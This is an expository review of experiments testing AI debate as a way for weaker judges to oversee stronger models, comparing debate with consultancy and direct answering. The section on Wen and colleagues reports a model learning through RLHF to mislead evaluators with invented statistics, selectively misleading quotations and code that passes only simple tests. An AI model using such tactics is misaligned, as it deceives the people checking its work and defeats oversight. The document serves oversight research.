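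Of the hidden-text experiments, these results give the best reason to think that an opponent does more than supply extra evidence. Human debates revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% for human consultancies, yet judges were right more often after debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an opponent has every reason to refute it and doesn't, so debaters need to quote less. A consultant's claims are untrustworthy from the start, and the consultant can make up for that only by quoting the story.

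A simpler explanation fits nearly as well. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that would expose it, but an opponent would have quoted that passage. In 52% of wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence. If this is the main reason debate won, the opponent was still contributing hidden evidence, only better chosen. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because a judge who hasn't read the story can't check for omissions either way.

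GPT-4's performance as a debater also suggests that evidence matters. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for the humans. Judges complained that they had trouble getting it to quote new passages.

Michael and colleagues had no full-source baseline, but they estimated the best score a judge could expect. After each debate, they asked the debaters, who had read the story, how correct the official answer was. Some official answers were arguable or plainly wrong, which put the ceiling at about 92.5%. This happens to equal the score of the model judge that read the stories in the other study, but here it reflects flaws in the questions rather than reading ability. Judges nearly always started close to 50–50, so if 50% is the lower baseline, debate recovered 34 of the 42.5 percentage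 points, or 80% of the gap. This figure is rough because both endpoints are estimates.

### Training debaters and separating out the rebuttal

Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters to win, which brings the test closer to how developers would use debate. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on transcripts from the two earlier studies, then had it debate copies of itself. At some points it wrote two speeches for the same side, and they trained it to favour the one that left the judge more confident in its answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, partly because the untrained version sided with a consultant 72% of the time.

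In this experiment the judge was a more capable model than the debaters, whose only advantage was access to the story. On 433 questions, judge accuracy was four points higher with fully trained debaters than with debaters trained only to imitate transcripts (p < 0.000001). Training a consultant to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

The baselines separate the effects of hearing both sides from the effects of rebuttal. In double consultancy, a different consultant argues for each answer without seeing the other's speeches. The judge reads both sets of speeches together, but they contain no rebuttals.

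| Protocol in Arnesen and colleagues | What the judge has to go on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies in the second turn | 77% |

Debate led ordinary consultancy by nine points, and seven of those appeared even when neither side answered the other. Rebuttal therefore explains at most two points, and even those may have another cause. In a further test, judges were just as accurate with one-turn debates, which allow no replies, as with two-turn debates.

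With one turn, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge and differ only in how the model was trained. For most of the second half of training, judges still did significantly better with the models trained for debate. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that having an opponent during training discourages tricks that work only when no one argues back. By the end of training, the debate models quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants quoted less than at the start, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated their first.

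This is strong evidence that rebuttal contributed little in this experiment, but two features of the design put rebuttal at a disadvantage. A model with eight billion parameters may be bad at rebuttal, and the paper doesn't rule this out. Rebuttal is also hard to use when the text is hidden from the judge. If one debater complains that the other has taken a line out of context, the judge can't check, so the complaint does little to help the judge unless it comes with another quotation.

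The judge wasn't simply adopting the debaters' opinions, however. Left to choose a side, the debate model that had only imitated transcripts picked the correct one 66% of the time. On the questions where it would have picked the wrong side, judges still reached the right answer after 65.7% of debates. (The model had learned to argue and not to answer questions, so its choices may understate what it knew.)

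### The case for hiding the text

Researchers who use this design defend it as a stand-in for expertise. A researcher involved in both New York University experiments explains why in the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Researchers would ideally test oversight on questions that no human can answer, but then nobody could check the verdicts. They usually get around this with "sandwiching", which tests whether a non-expert with help from an AI system can match an expert. Good sandwiching tests are hard to set up and repeat, so experimenters treat someone who has read the story as the expert and someone who hasn't as the non-expert.

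Michael and colleagues think hiding the text fairly imitates judging systems that know much more than the judge does. Like Irving and colleagues, they also have in mind sources too long for any overseer to read, where a debate that settles a question by revealing 3.5% of the text would be very useful. This is a good answer to the objection that the judge could have just read the story. These stories are short enough to give to a model, but the sources behind a difficult question may not be.

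Khan and colleagues add some practical reasons for hiding the story. Models trained to be honest often concede when told to defend a wrong answer in mathematics, while a long story contains genuine quotations that can support either side. Hiding the story also lets experimenters use the most capable model available as the judge, which matters because weaker judges produced confusing results. Finally, it forces the judge to use the debate, whereas a judge who knew as much as the debaters could ignore the transcript and answer alone. That helps when comparing different kinds of debate, but it is a poor reason to expect the results to carry over to judges who can read the story, since debate would have to improve on the answers they could reach alone.

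Hiding a text from the judge imitates some kinds of expertise better than others. Someone who hasn't read a story can understand a line quoted from it, but a layperson shown a line from a physics derivation may still not understand it. Michael and colleagues share Barnes and Christiano's concern about knowledge that comes from many examples, and note that their judges had no strong opinions to overcome because the stories were made up. Arnesen and colleagues also warn that access to a text may be a poor proxy for differences in reasoning ability.

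The argument that overseers can't read everything is stronger, but it changes the baseline for debate. If overseers can't read the whole source, debate should be compared with methods that find the right passages using fewer resources, such as a search tool or a single model that picks out excerpts for both answers. The success of quotations without arguments suggests that these methods could be competitive. But two opponents picked the quotations in that test, and a neutral tool might miss passages that a motivated opponent would find.

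A judge who has limited time to search the source falls between one who can't see it and one who can read all of it. Parrish and colleagues gave their judges 90 seconds with the passage, and those judges may have learned more from skimming it than from the debaters. Michael and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why debate worked for their own judges but not for those of Parrish and colleagues.

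## Judges with limited access to the source

A judge may have access to the source but lack the time or patience to read it. Two experiments from 2022 put people in this position, using passages from QuALITY, and arguments did not make the judges more accurate in either one. Later summaries are imprecise about the details. For example, Michael and colleagues say that both experiments gave judges 90 seconds with the passage, but only the first did.

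### Ninety seconds with a passage

In the one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read the passages and argue for assigned answers. They had 500 characters for each argument and attached one to three quotations of up to 250 characters. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for wrong answers, which are harder to defend. The two arguments on each question were written independently, without rebuttals.

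The judges were 194 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They could study the question and its two possible answers for as long as they liked before starting a timer. The whole passage then appeared for 90 seconds, either alone, with both writers' quotations, or with the quotations and the arguments. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to its place in the passage. When the time ran out, everything disappeared and the judge had 30 more seconds to choose. The released data contain 2,944 arguments (1,472 pairs) on 112 passages; the researchers withheld arguments about passages in QuALITY's private test set.

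Most of the passages were about 5,000 words long. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a judge could read about 375 words in 90 seconds, or 7.5% of a passage. Judges did better than this suggests because they could search for words from the question.

The accuracy figures below are grouped by how the researchers chose the wrong answer. Some wrong answers had fooled hurried readers, some had seemed the most tempting to people who read the whole passage, and some met both criteria.

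| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Passage alone | Passage and quotations | Passage, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points in every comparison, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

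Judges who got both the arguments and the quotations still did 1 to 5 points better than judges who had only the passage. The gain probably came from the quotations, as the quotations-only condition shows. Without that condition, the experiment would have looked like a small success for debate. Khan and colleagues found much the same when they removed the arguments from debates about hidden stories.

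Parrish and colleagues suggest several reasons why the arguments didn't help, including mistrust. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had chosen to ignore them, some after finding them misleading. But judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them.

The time limit is another possible reason, but the evidence for this is weak. In a pilot, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same accuracy. In the main experiment, the median judge with arguments finished in 57 seconds and left a third of the time unused. Judges earned 15 cents a task plus 40 cents for a correct answer, which gave them a reason to hurry, so they may have lacked effort more than time. They also chose an answer about 4 percentage points more often for each extra quotation attached to it.

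The remaining explanation was that the debaters never responded to each other's arguments. A debater can leave a weakness in an argument if nobody will point it out, and a judge with 90 seconds is unlikely to find it.

### Five minutes and a reply

The two-turn experiment tested that explanation. New writers read the existing arguments and wrote counter-arguments, and they could add more quotations. Parrish and colleagues also found better judges by trying out 32 freelancers and keeping the 16 who performed best.

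These judges could see the passage throughout and had up to five minutes for a first verdict and five more for a second. The researchers based the limit on the pilot, adding the time slower judges spent on the opening arguments to the time they spent once they could see the passage. Five minutes is enough to read about a quarter of a 5,000-word story. Every judge saw quotations, but only some tasks included arguments. In those tasks, the counter-arguments appeared before the second verdict. Judges could abstain.

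When the pay gave judges only a weak reason to abstain, 74.8% of second verdicts were correct without arguments and 72.2% with them. The share of wrong verdicts was 17.5% without arguments and 20.7% with them, and judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that judges would do better to abstain when they were less than 75% confident. Correct verdicts fell to 66.7% without arguments and 64.7% with them, because judges abstained on about a fifth of the questions. Among the verdicts they gave, 83% were correct with or without arguments.

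None of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The experiment gives no sign of a large benefit, but the paper doesn't report how many questions the judges answered, so it's hard to tell how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

The counter-arguments had little effect on accuracy. Under the weak incentive, judges who saw arguments were 72.8% accurate before the counter-arguments and 72.2% accurate after them. Under the strong incentive, their accuracy rose by 4 points between the two verdicts, but it also rose by 3 points among judges who never saw an argument.

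The researchers suspect that the arguments didn't help the judges because of the questions. Some called for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a skilled writer could make a fair case for either answer. Opposing arguments on such a question may leave the judge no closer to an answer. Bad writing doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers read four of the passages and rated every argument and counter-argument about them, the averages were all above 7 out of 10, and between 85% and 90% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer.

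### Too many differences for a verdict

The later experiment by Michael and colleagues, in which debate did help, changed almost everything at once.

| | One-turn experiment | Two-turn experiment | Human debates in Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge could read | Whole passage | Whole passage | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Time | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per verdict | Unlimited |
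| Exchange | One argument per side | One argument and one reply per side | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| People arguing | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Comparison | Passage, with or without quotations | Passage with quotations | Consultancy |

Michael and colleagues credit their result to hiding the story from the judges, holding longer exchanges, and letting the judges ask questions. They add that a debater who may face another round has more reason to avoid claims an opponent could refute than one who knows the exchange ends after one reply.

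Access to the text could easily explain why debate's advantage was smaller, because judges who can skim the story start from a higher baseline. It explains their lower final accuracy less well, because a judge who has the story can ignore it and read the debate. Yet the judges with arguments in the two-turn experiment were right on 78% of the verdicts they gave under the weak incentive, while judges who never saw the story were right after 84% of human debates. Skimming may have taken attention away from the arguments, or the freelancers may have argued less well than the debaters did. The questions may also have been harder, and Michael and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute scores for that reason.

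The studies are also hard to compare because they tested different things. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments add anything to quotations, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed debaters are better than one unreliable consultant. The same debates could produce both results. Hiding the text is also not enough to make arguments useful, since they made the model judge less accurate in the quotation test by Khan and colleagues. When arguments didn't help judges who could see the text, that access may not have been the reason.

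An experiment to isolate the effect of access would give the same debates to similar judges and vary only how long they could see the passage. Without such an experiment, the two null results are fair evidence that short written arguments do little to help a hurried reader who already has good quotations, but they don't show that debate fails whenever the judge can see the source.

### Critiques of summaries

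Evaluators can miss a lot even when they have the source. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries and tested whether this helped people who could read the original text. Nobody defended the summaries, so the evaluators had help from only one side.

Contract workers received a passage of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens and a summary of one aspect of it, and listed as many flaws in the summary as they could. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. In one condition they worked alone, and in the other they saw up to eight critiques written by the model.

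Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their human author had planted and tried to make hard to spot. Unassisted workers found it 27% of the time, and workers with the model's critiques found it 45% of the time. The assisted workers don't seem to have accepted whatever the model wrote, since the people who planted the flaws judged 71% of their criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted workers' criticisms. In an earlier run, workers with eight critiques listed 1.31 criticisms per summary, compared with 0.74 for workers without them, and both groups took about six minutes.

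This clearly helped people who had the source, although they still missed more than half of the planted flaws. It's less clear that it led to better verdicts. Comparing answers is closer to a debate judge's task than listing flaws, because a judge has to reach a verdict. When workers compared answers, critiques written by people made them significantly more accurate, but the gain from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise.

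Saunders and colleagues also simulated a very short proposer-critic debate using only models. One model wrote critiques of a summary, and the best critique was scored on whether a person was predicted to find it helpful. A helpful critique counted against the summary. This method was worse at telling honest summaries from misleading ones than a model trained directly to predict whether people would find any flaw. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness score favoured nitpicks. In one of their samples, the model's highest-scoring critique of a summary about human rights correctly said that "principals" should be "principles", which doesn't help anyone decide whether the summary is misleading.

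The experiment used OpenAI's 2022 models, and today's models write far better critiques. It is still useful evidence about the readers, who missed most of the planted flaws when they worked alone with the text.

### One persuasive answer and three minutes to check it

A model can also exploit a reader's limited attention. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers. They then applied RLHF with an automatic reward that imitated human approval. They derived one version of the reward from verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected, and another from the preferences of people comparing chatbots on a public website.

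Afterwards, 35 freelance evaluators checked the answers. Each had three minutes and could see the whole passage, the question, both possible answers and the model's argument. No second model argued for the other answer. In a similar experiment on programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF | All judgments wrong, before → after RLHF |
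|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The training barely improved the model's answers but made the wrong ones more convincing. When the model was trained with the first reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, even though they had the passage and used the full three minutes.

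In one case the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The evaluator could in principle have searched the passage for them. A program like the quotation checker in the hidden-text experiments does that automatically, but it wouldn't have caught the model's other habits, which included picking genuine but misleading fragments of the passage and hiding small errors of cause and effect in an otherwise consistent argument.

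In the programming experiment, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own. It learned to write programs that passed such tests and failed harder ones. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on testing even more.

When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead of imitated approval, the models misled people far less often, which points to the flawed reward as the cause. But the models had about seven billion parameters and are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current system would mislead a current evaluator. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a language model in conversation with people persuaded them of true and false claims equally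 well when they began with little confidence in their view. The model was less successful at arguing for a falsehood when they were already confident of the truth. A judge who has had time to find one decisive passage may have some of that protection.

### Pointing to the right passage

The judges and evaluators in these experiments could see everything they needed but didn't know where to look. Under these conditions, the best-supported use of debate is to point them to the right place. In the one-turn experiment, quotations cut the median time per question from 69 seconds to 54 and raised accuracy.

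Saunders and colleagues found that adding supporting quotations to the model's critiques saved workers a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting words that the critique and the passage had in common saved almost as much time. This is consistent with the earlier result because the workers already had the critiques, and could learn what to look for from one such as "the answer should mention that the setting is a video game". In both experiments, most of the benefit came from the first pointer, and further material added little.

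A single interested party will point the judge only to evidence that helps its case, as the model trained by Wen and colleagues did. An opponent could direct the judge to the sentence after the quotation, and a judge with the passage could read it, unlike one who can't see the source. Wen and colleagues didn't include an opponent, so it is untested whether one would have kept the selective evidence from misleading judges.

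The value of the debaters' help depends on how much of the source the judge can read. It could matter a lot to a person who has five minutes to read a long story, and much less to a model judge that can process the whole story at once.

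## Closed questions, mathematics and images with nothing hidden

The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest to a controlled comparison of debate with and without a hidden source. The researchers used the same debaters on nine tasks. In three, only the debaters could read a text, and in the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. With a hidden text, debate helped three of the four judges. On the five closed question-answering tasks, it helped one judge, made no significant difference to another, and left two less accurate than when they answered alone.

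### Nine tasks and four judges

Each task had 128 questions with two possible answers. Where the original test offered more than two, the researchers generally kept the correct answer and picked one wrong answer at random. Khan and colleagues had used the most tempting wrong answer for their stories. A random wrong answer is usually easier to reject, so this choice probably raised the scores of judges who answered alone.

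| Task | What the questions are about | What only the debaters see |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no facts from Wikipedia | The article |
| GPQA with explanation | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the correct answer |
| MMLU | School and college subjects | Nothing |
| GSM8KQA | School mathematics, answered by short programs | Nothing |
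| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Topics on which models tend to repeat human misconceptions | Nothing |
| GPQA | The same science questions, without the explanation | Nothing |
| MMMU | College-level questions about images | Nothing |

One BoolQ question asks whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. In a sample debate, both debaters quoted the article's statement that the cystic duct joins another duct to form the common bile duct. One argued that this made the cystic duct part of the common bile duct, and so the same thing. The other argued that two ducts that merge must be distinct. A judge who knew no anatomy could settle the question from either debater's quotation.

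In the closed tasks, debaters have no comparable text to quote. In one mathematics problem that Kenton and colleagues give as an example, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the judge has to say how many hours she needs for 120 pages. The two candidate answers are short Python programs, only one of which gives the right result. A judge can work out that Joy needs fifteen lots of 20 minutes, or five hours, and then read the programs to see which one does the same calculation. For the logic puzzles, the researchers made a wrong version of a correct chain of reasoning by negating statements in it, for example by changing "is" to "is not".

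Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters in the main tests. Each debate had three rounds, with both sides writing at the same time. For each turn, the model wrote four drafts of up to 150 words and chose the most persuasive one. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Developers have since replaced all of these models several times, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current judge would score. The comparison between tasks is still useful because the debaters stayed the same while access to a source changed.

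### Debate against a judge answering alone

| Judge | Three tasks with a hidden text | Five closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better than direct answering | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

On the reading tasks, all four judges did best when they had the article. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model uses information best by reading it directly.

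GPT-3.5's improvement on the closed tasks (p = 0.037) is weak evidence that debate helps when nothing is hidden. Two other judges got worse. Even if debate had no effect on any judge, four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because all four judges answered the same questions and so the tests weren't independent.

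The researchers set aside two of the judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro's results are weak evidence about oversight because it was judging copies of itself. Both exclusions are defensible. Gemma 7B also gained nothing on the reading tasks, where the debaters could give it verified quotations, which suggests that it couldn't make use of any kind of transcript. There was no capability gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the debaters. The results for the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, suggest a small benefit from debate or none.

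Even so, the lack of an information gap explains only why debate didn't help Gemini 1.5 Pro, not why it lowered the model's score. A judge that knows as much as the debaters could ignore them and score the same as it does alone. The debates must therefore have led Gemini 1.5 Pro to change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

The image task has the same limitation, because only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images and it had to play every role. The difference between debate and direct answering was not significant (p = 0.11), but the sample was only 128 questions. With a judge that is right about 75% of the time, a sample that size gives a single accuracy figure a margin of error of roughly 7.5 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

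Debate did beat consultancy on the closed tasks. For images, the paper's main text says consultancy was significantly worse than the other protocols, but an appendix says its difference from debate was not significant. Later work still cites the comparison with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, for instance, summarizes the debate experiments as showing that judges do worse with a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. That is accurate, but it doesn't establish that debate helps the judge. On closed questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged better with two debaters than with one consultant, but it judged best without either.

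Direct answering is a much harder baseline to beat on closed tasks than on hidden stories, because a judge can solve a school mathematics problem alone but is close to guessing about a story it can't read. Some judges may also have remembered the answers, since MMLU and GSM8K had been public for years when these models came out. A high baseline score on MMLU could therefore come from either memory or knowledge of the subject.

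### Earlier failures without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues chose stories for their main experiments partly because they had already found debate disappointing without a hidden text. In tests described in an appendix, GPT-4 played both the debaters and the judge on ten public question sets. Debate was less accurate than GPT-4 answering alone on every set except TruthfulQA. The baseline was demanding because, for each set, it was the best result from several ways of prompting a single model, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

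Khan and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, Claude 2, on debates between copies of GPT-4. Its accuracy on tasks such as MMLU was no higher than it was without help. They suspected that Claude 2 was bad at weighing arguments and recommended trying again with the next generation of models. The closed tasks of 2024 were in effect that second attempt, and the results were only slightly better. Kenton and colleagues overlook the Claude 2 test when they describe the earlier tests as covering only judges that matched the debaters.

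The debaters tended to concede when they had to defend a wrong answer. This should have inflated debate's score, because a concession gives the judge the right answer. Debate still lost, which makes these failures look worse for it.

Khan and colleagues thought the questions might be too easy, since GPT-4 alone scored above 70% on all ten sets. They turned to GPQA, where it scored below 40% on the original questions even with examples and step-by-step reasoning. They report this attempt only anecdotally, but the debaters apparently didn't know enough science to build a persuasive case. Debate needs questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't answer alone, and the judge must still be able to follow the arguments.

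### The same science questions with an explanation

Kenton and colleagues used GPQA in two forms. In the closed form, everyone had only the question and two answers. In the other, the debaters also had an expert's detailed explanation of the correct answer, which they could quote to the judge. Because both forms use the same questions, comparing them seems to be exactly what is needed to measure the value of hidden evidence.

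The explanation adds a hidden source, but it also tells the debaters which answer is right and why, which the researchers say makes the task much simpler. If judges did better with it, at least two causes would be hard to separate. The judge receives certified quotations, and the debater on the correct side understands the science better. The explanation also favors that debater, because it contains little the opponent can use.

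The full-source baseline also means something different when the source is the expert's explanation, because the judge has more or less been told the answer and doesn't have to find and interpret the relevant part, as they would with a whole story.

The researchers also tested for significance by type of task, not for this pair. The design is more useful than the result. A cleaner version would keep the explanation in every condition and change only who can read or quote it. If the debaters could read it but not quote it, any benefit would have to come through their own arguments. If the judge could read it as well, the experiment would show whether debate adds anything to a good explanation. The researchers chose image questions with expert explanations partly to allow a more controlled comparison on them later.

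### More rounds, better arguments and more reasoning

Kenton and colleagues varied the procedure in several ways and found that very few of the changes made a difference. This is unexpected if argument helps a judge who has all the material, because more or better argument ought then to help further.

Cutting the debate from three rounds to one, which removes all rebuttal, had no significant effect. Letting the second debater see the first one's argument before writing had no significant effect either, and neither did letting each debater choose the best of four drafts. The researchers call the results on rounds and drafts mildly negative signs for debate as a training method, because picking the most persuasive of several drafts crudely imitates training a model to persuade. They add that trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds better.

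The quality of the debaters mattered less on closed questions than on stories. In a separate test, five debaters of different strengths wrote single opening arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings. The researchers converted the wins into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the tasks with a hidden text, debates between stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts. On the closed tasks, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less from one debater to another, probably because the judge could rely largely on its own opinion instead of depending on the debaters for facts about a hidden article.

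These ratings are somewhat encouraging for debate, because every debater did better when it argued for the correct answer. The advantage was especially clear on closed tasks, but it did not clearly grow as the debaters got stronger. Khan and colleagues had found such growth on stories, and a developer who hopes to use debate on much more capable models would want to see it here too.

Giving the judges six worked examples did not significantly improve their performance. Asking them to reason step by step before answering either made no significant difference or made them worse. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning pays less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

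If this explanation is right, it weakens the case for debate as oversight, because weak judges did best when they adopted an argument instead of thinking it through. That works as long as the better argument usually sounds better, but the judge isn't checking anything. The experiment can't confirm the explanation, though. Models built to reason at length before answering have become standard since 2024, so the same test with a current judge could well come out differently.

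### When the judge misses a flaw the debater has found

The researchers also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, had picked the wrong answer. Half came from PrOntoQA and half from TruthfulQA.

The judge made a logical error in 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA failures, even though these logic puzzles should be ideal for debate. The question states every premise, and the honest debater only has to point to one statement in the wrong answer that contradicts the correct chain of reasoning. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge ruled against it anyway. In the twelfth failure, the honest side debated poorly.

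| Main cause of the judge's error on TruthfulQA | Debates |
|---|---|
| The question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater used a reading that suited its answer | 6 |
| The honest debater argued badly | 2 |
| The judge overlooked part of the question | 2 |
| The judge made a logical error | 1 |
| Nobody could settle the question without outside information | 1 |

When the story was hidden from them, the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study went wrong mostly because the correct debater had chosen poor quotations, and hardly ever because of their own bad logic. On PrOntoQA, by contrast, the judge had all the evidence from the start, and the debater's help in finding the faulty step was often good enough. The remaining weakness was the judge's ability to check that step. This comparison is loose, because the judges were human in one study and a model in the other, and it covers only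 a dozen puzzles. But it suggests that better debaters would not have prevented most of the PrOntoQA errors.

This is also a problem for the argument that debate works by reducing a long piece of reasoning to a single disputed step, because the reduction helps only if the judge gets that step right. In the earlier break-even calculation, the share of questions that a judge can settle by checking was a free choice. These debates suggest that the share can be low even when checking looks easy.

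### Why the researchers remained hopeful

Kenton and colleagues admit that their results are not what they would consider strong evidence for debate, but they give reasons not to dismiss it. One is that they trained no models, and a model prompted to argue may differ greatly from the trained debaters that the theory describes. Members of the same group later trained debaters in the 2026 study of mathematics debates.

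Their other main reply is that judges may perform below their ability in a debate but near their best when answering directly, which would bias the comparison against debate. Developers tune models to answer questions and select training methods using question-answering tests, so models are less used to weighing two opposed arguments. The researchers suspect that a limited amount of training in judging debates could be enough for debate to beat direct answering.

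This fits the PrOntoQA failures fairly well. A model that overlooks a flaw someone has just described may be able to see it but not be used to the task, or it may be poor at logic. The transcripts don't show which. A fair test would train one judge on debates and another, for the same length of time, on answering the same kind of question alone. If only the debate judge received extra training, an improvement could be due to that training rather than to debate.

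Another of their caveats, by contrast, implies that debate's scores on the closed tasks may have been too high. Developers had trained all the debaters to be honest, among other things, and this may have handicapped whichever one had to defend a falsehood. If it did, the judge's task was easier than it would have been against a committed liar, and the comparison with direct answering made debate look better than it should have.

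### Letting the debater choose its side

Direct answering matters to a developer who wants to train on the verdicts, but the developer also needs a judge who notices when the stronger model is wrong. To study this, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate. They reused existing debates and took the protagonist, the debater who chooses its side, to be whichever one had defended the answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly.

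Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer to 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions. In open consultancy, judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, judges were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong.

On closed and image tasks, the strongest judge's overall accuracy was about the same under both protocols, while weaker judges did worse with open debate. This is partly because the questions the model gets right count for more in overall accuracy when the model is usually right. If it is right on 84% of questions, a judge who loses one percentage point of accuracy on those must gain more than five points on the other 16% to make up for it.

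A made-up example shows why overall accuracy is the wrong thing to look at here. Suppose a judge sides with a consultant 90% of the time, right or wrong. On closed questions its accuracy is

0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.772

Suppose that in open debate it sides with the protagonist 80% of the time when the protagonist is right and 50% when it is wrong. Its accuracy is then

0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.752

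Debate scores two points lower than consultancy. But the consultant wins 90% of the time whether its answer is right or wrong, so training it on the judge's verdicts would not push it towards correct answers. The protagonist in debate wins 80% of the time with a correct answer and 50% with a wrong one, so training would push it towards correct answers.

This is the best argument for debate from the closed tasks, though it has limits. The questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro gets wrong are probably harder than average, so the judge would have some trouble with them under any protocol. The analysis also leaves out the judge working alone, who might have rejected the stronger model's wrong answers just as often.

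### A calculator for the debaters

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, build a measure around the same concern. They ask how much better a model does with the judge when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one, and call this the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after a model has argued for that one. The two needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If *p*(true) is 0.8 and *p*(false) is 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms.

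The agent score difference identifies a judge who simply defers to the model. In a quick check on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side more than 90% of the time, so a judge who deferred to it would look very accurate. That judge's agent score difference would still be zero, because the judge would believe a lie just as readily.

For a debate with simultaneous turns and two copies of the same model, the measure depends only on how much probability the judge gives the true answer. A judge who gives the true answer 80% gives the false one 20%, and the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39. The same holds for a judge who answers alone and rewards whoever agrees with it. So when debate beats direct answering on this measure, the judge's estimates have improved. Kenton and colleagues mostly did not find this improvement on closed tasks.

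Sudhir and colleagues tested debate on 100 problems from GSM8K. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge and had no calculator. The five debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Debate outperformed every alternative, including direct answering. Consultancy was the only method they tried that did worse than direct answering. A single one-sided argument, which they use to represent RLHF, was no better than direct answering. As in the earlier experiments, extra turns made no significant difference.

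The calculator is a neat way to give debaters an advantage over the judge without hiding anything. Its results follow from the problem, so they add no information for an ideal reasoner, and the judge can check any sum by redoing it. Kenton and colleagues had suggested studying unequal access to tools in later work. The advantage is narrow, though, because most of the difficulty in a school mathematics problem lies in deciding which sums to do. The main comparison also averages over two stronger models with the calculator and three debaters without it, so it doesn't show how much the tool contributed.

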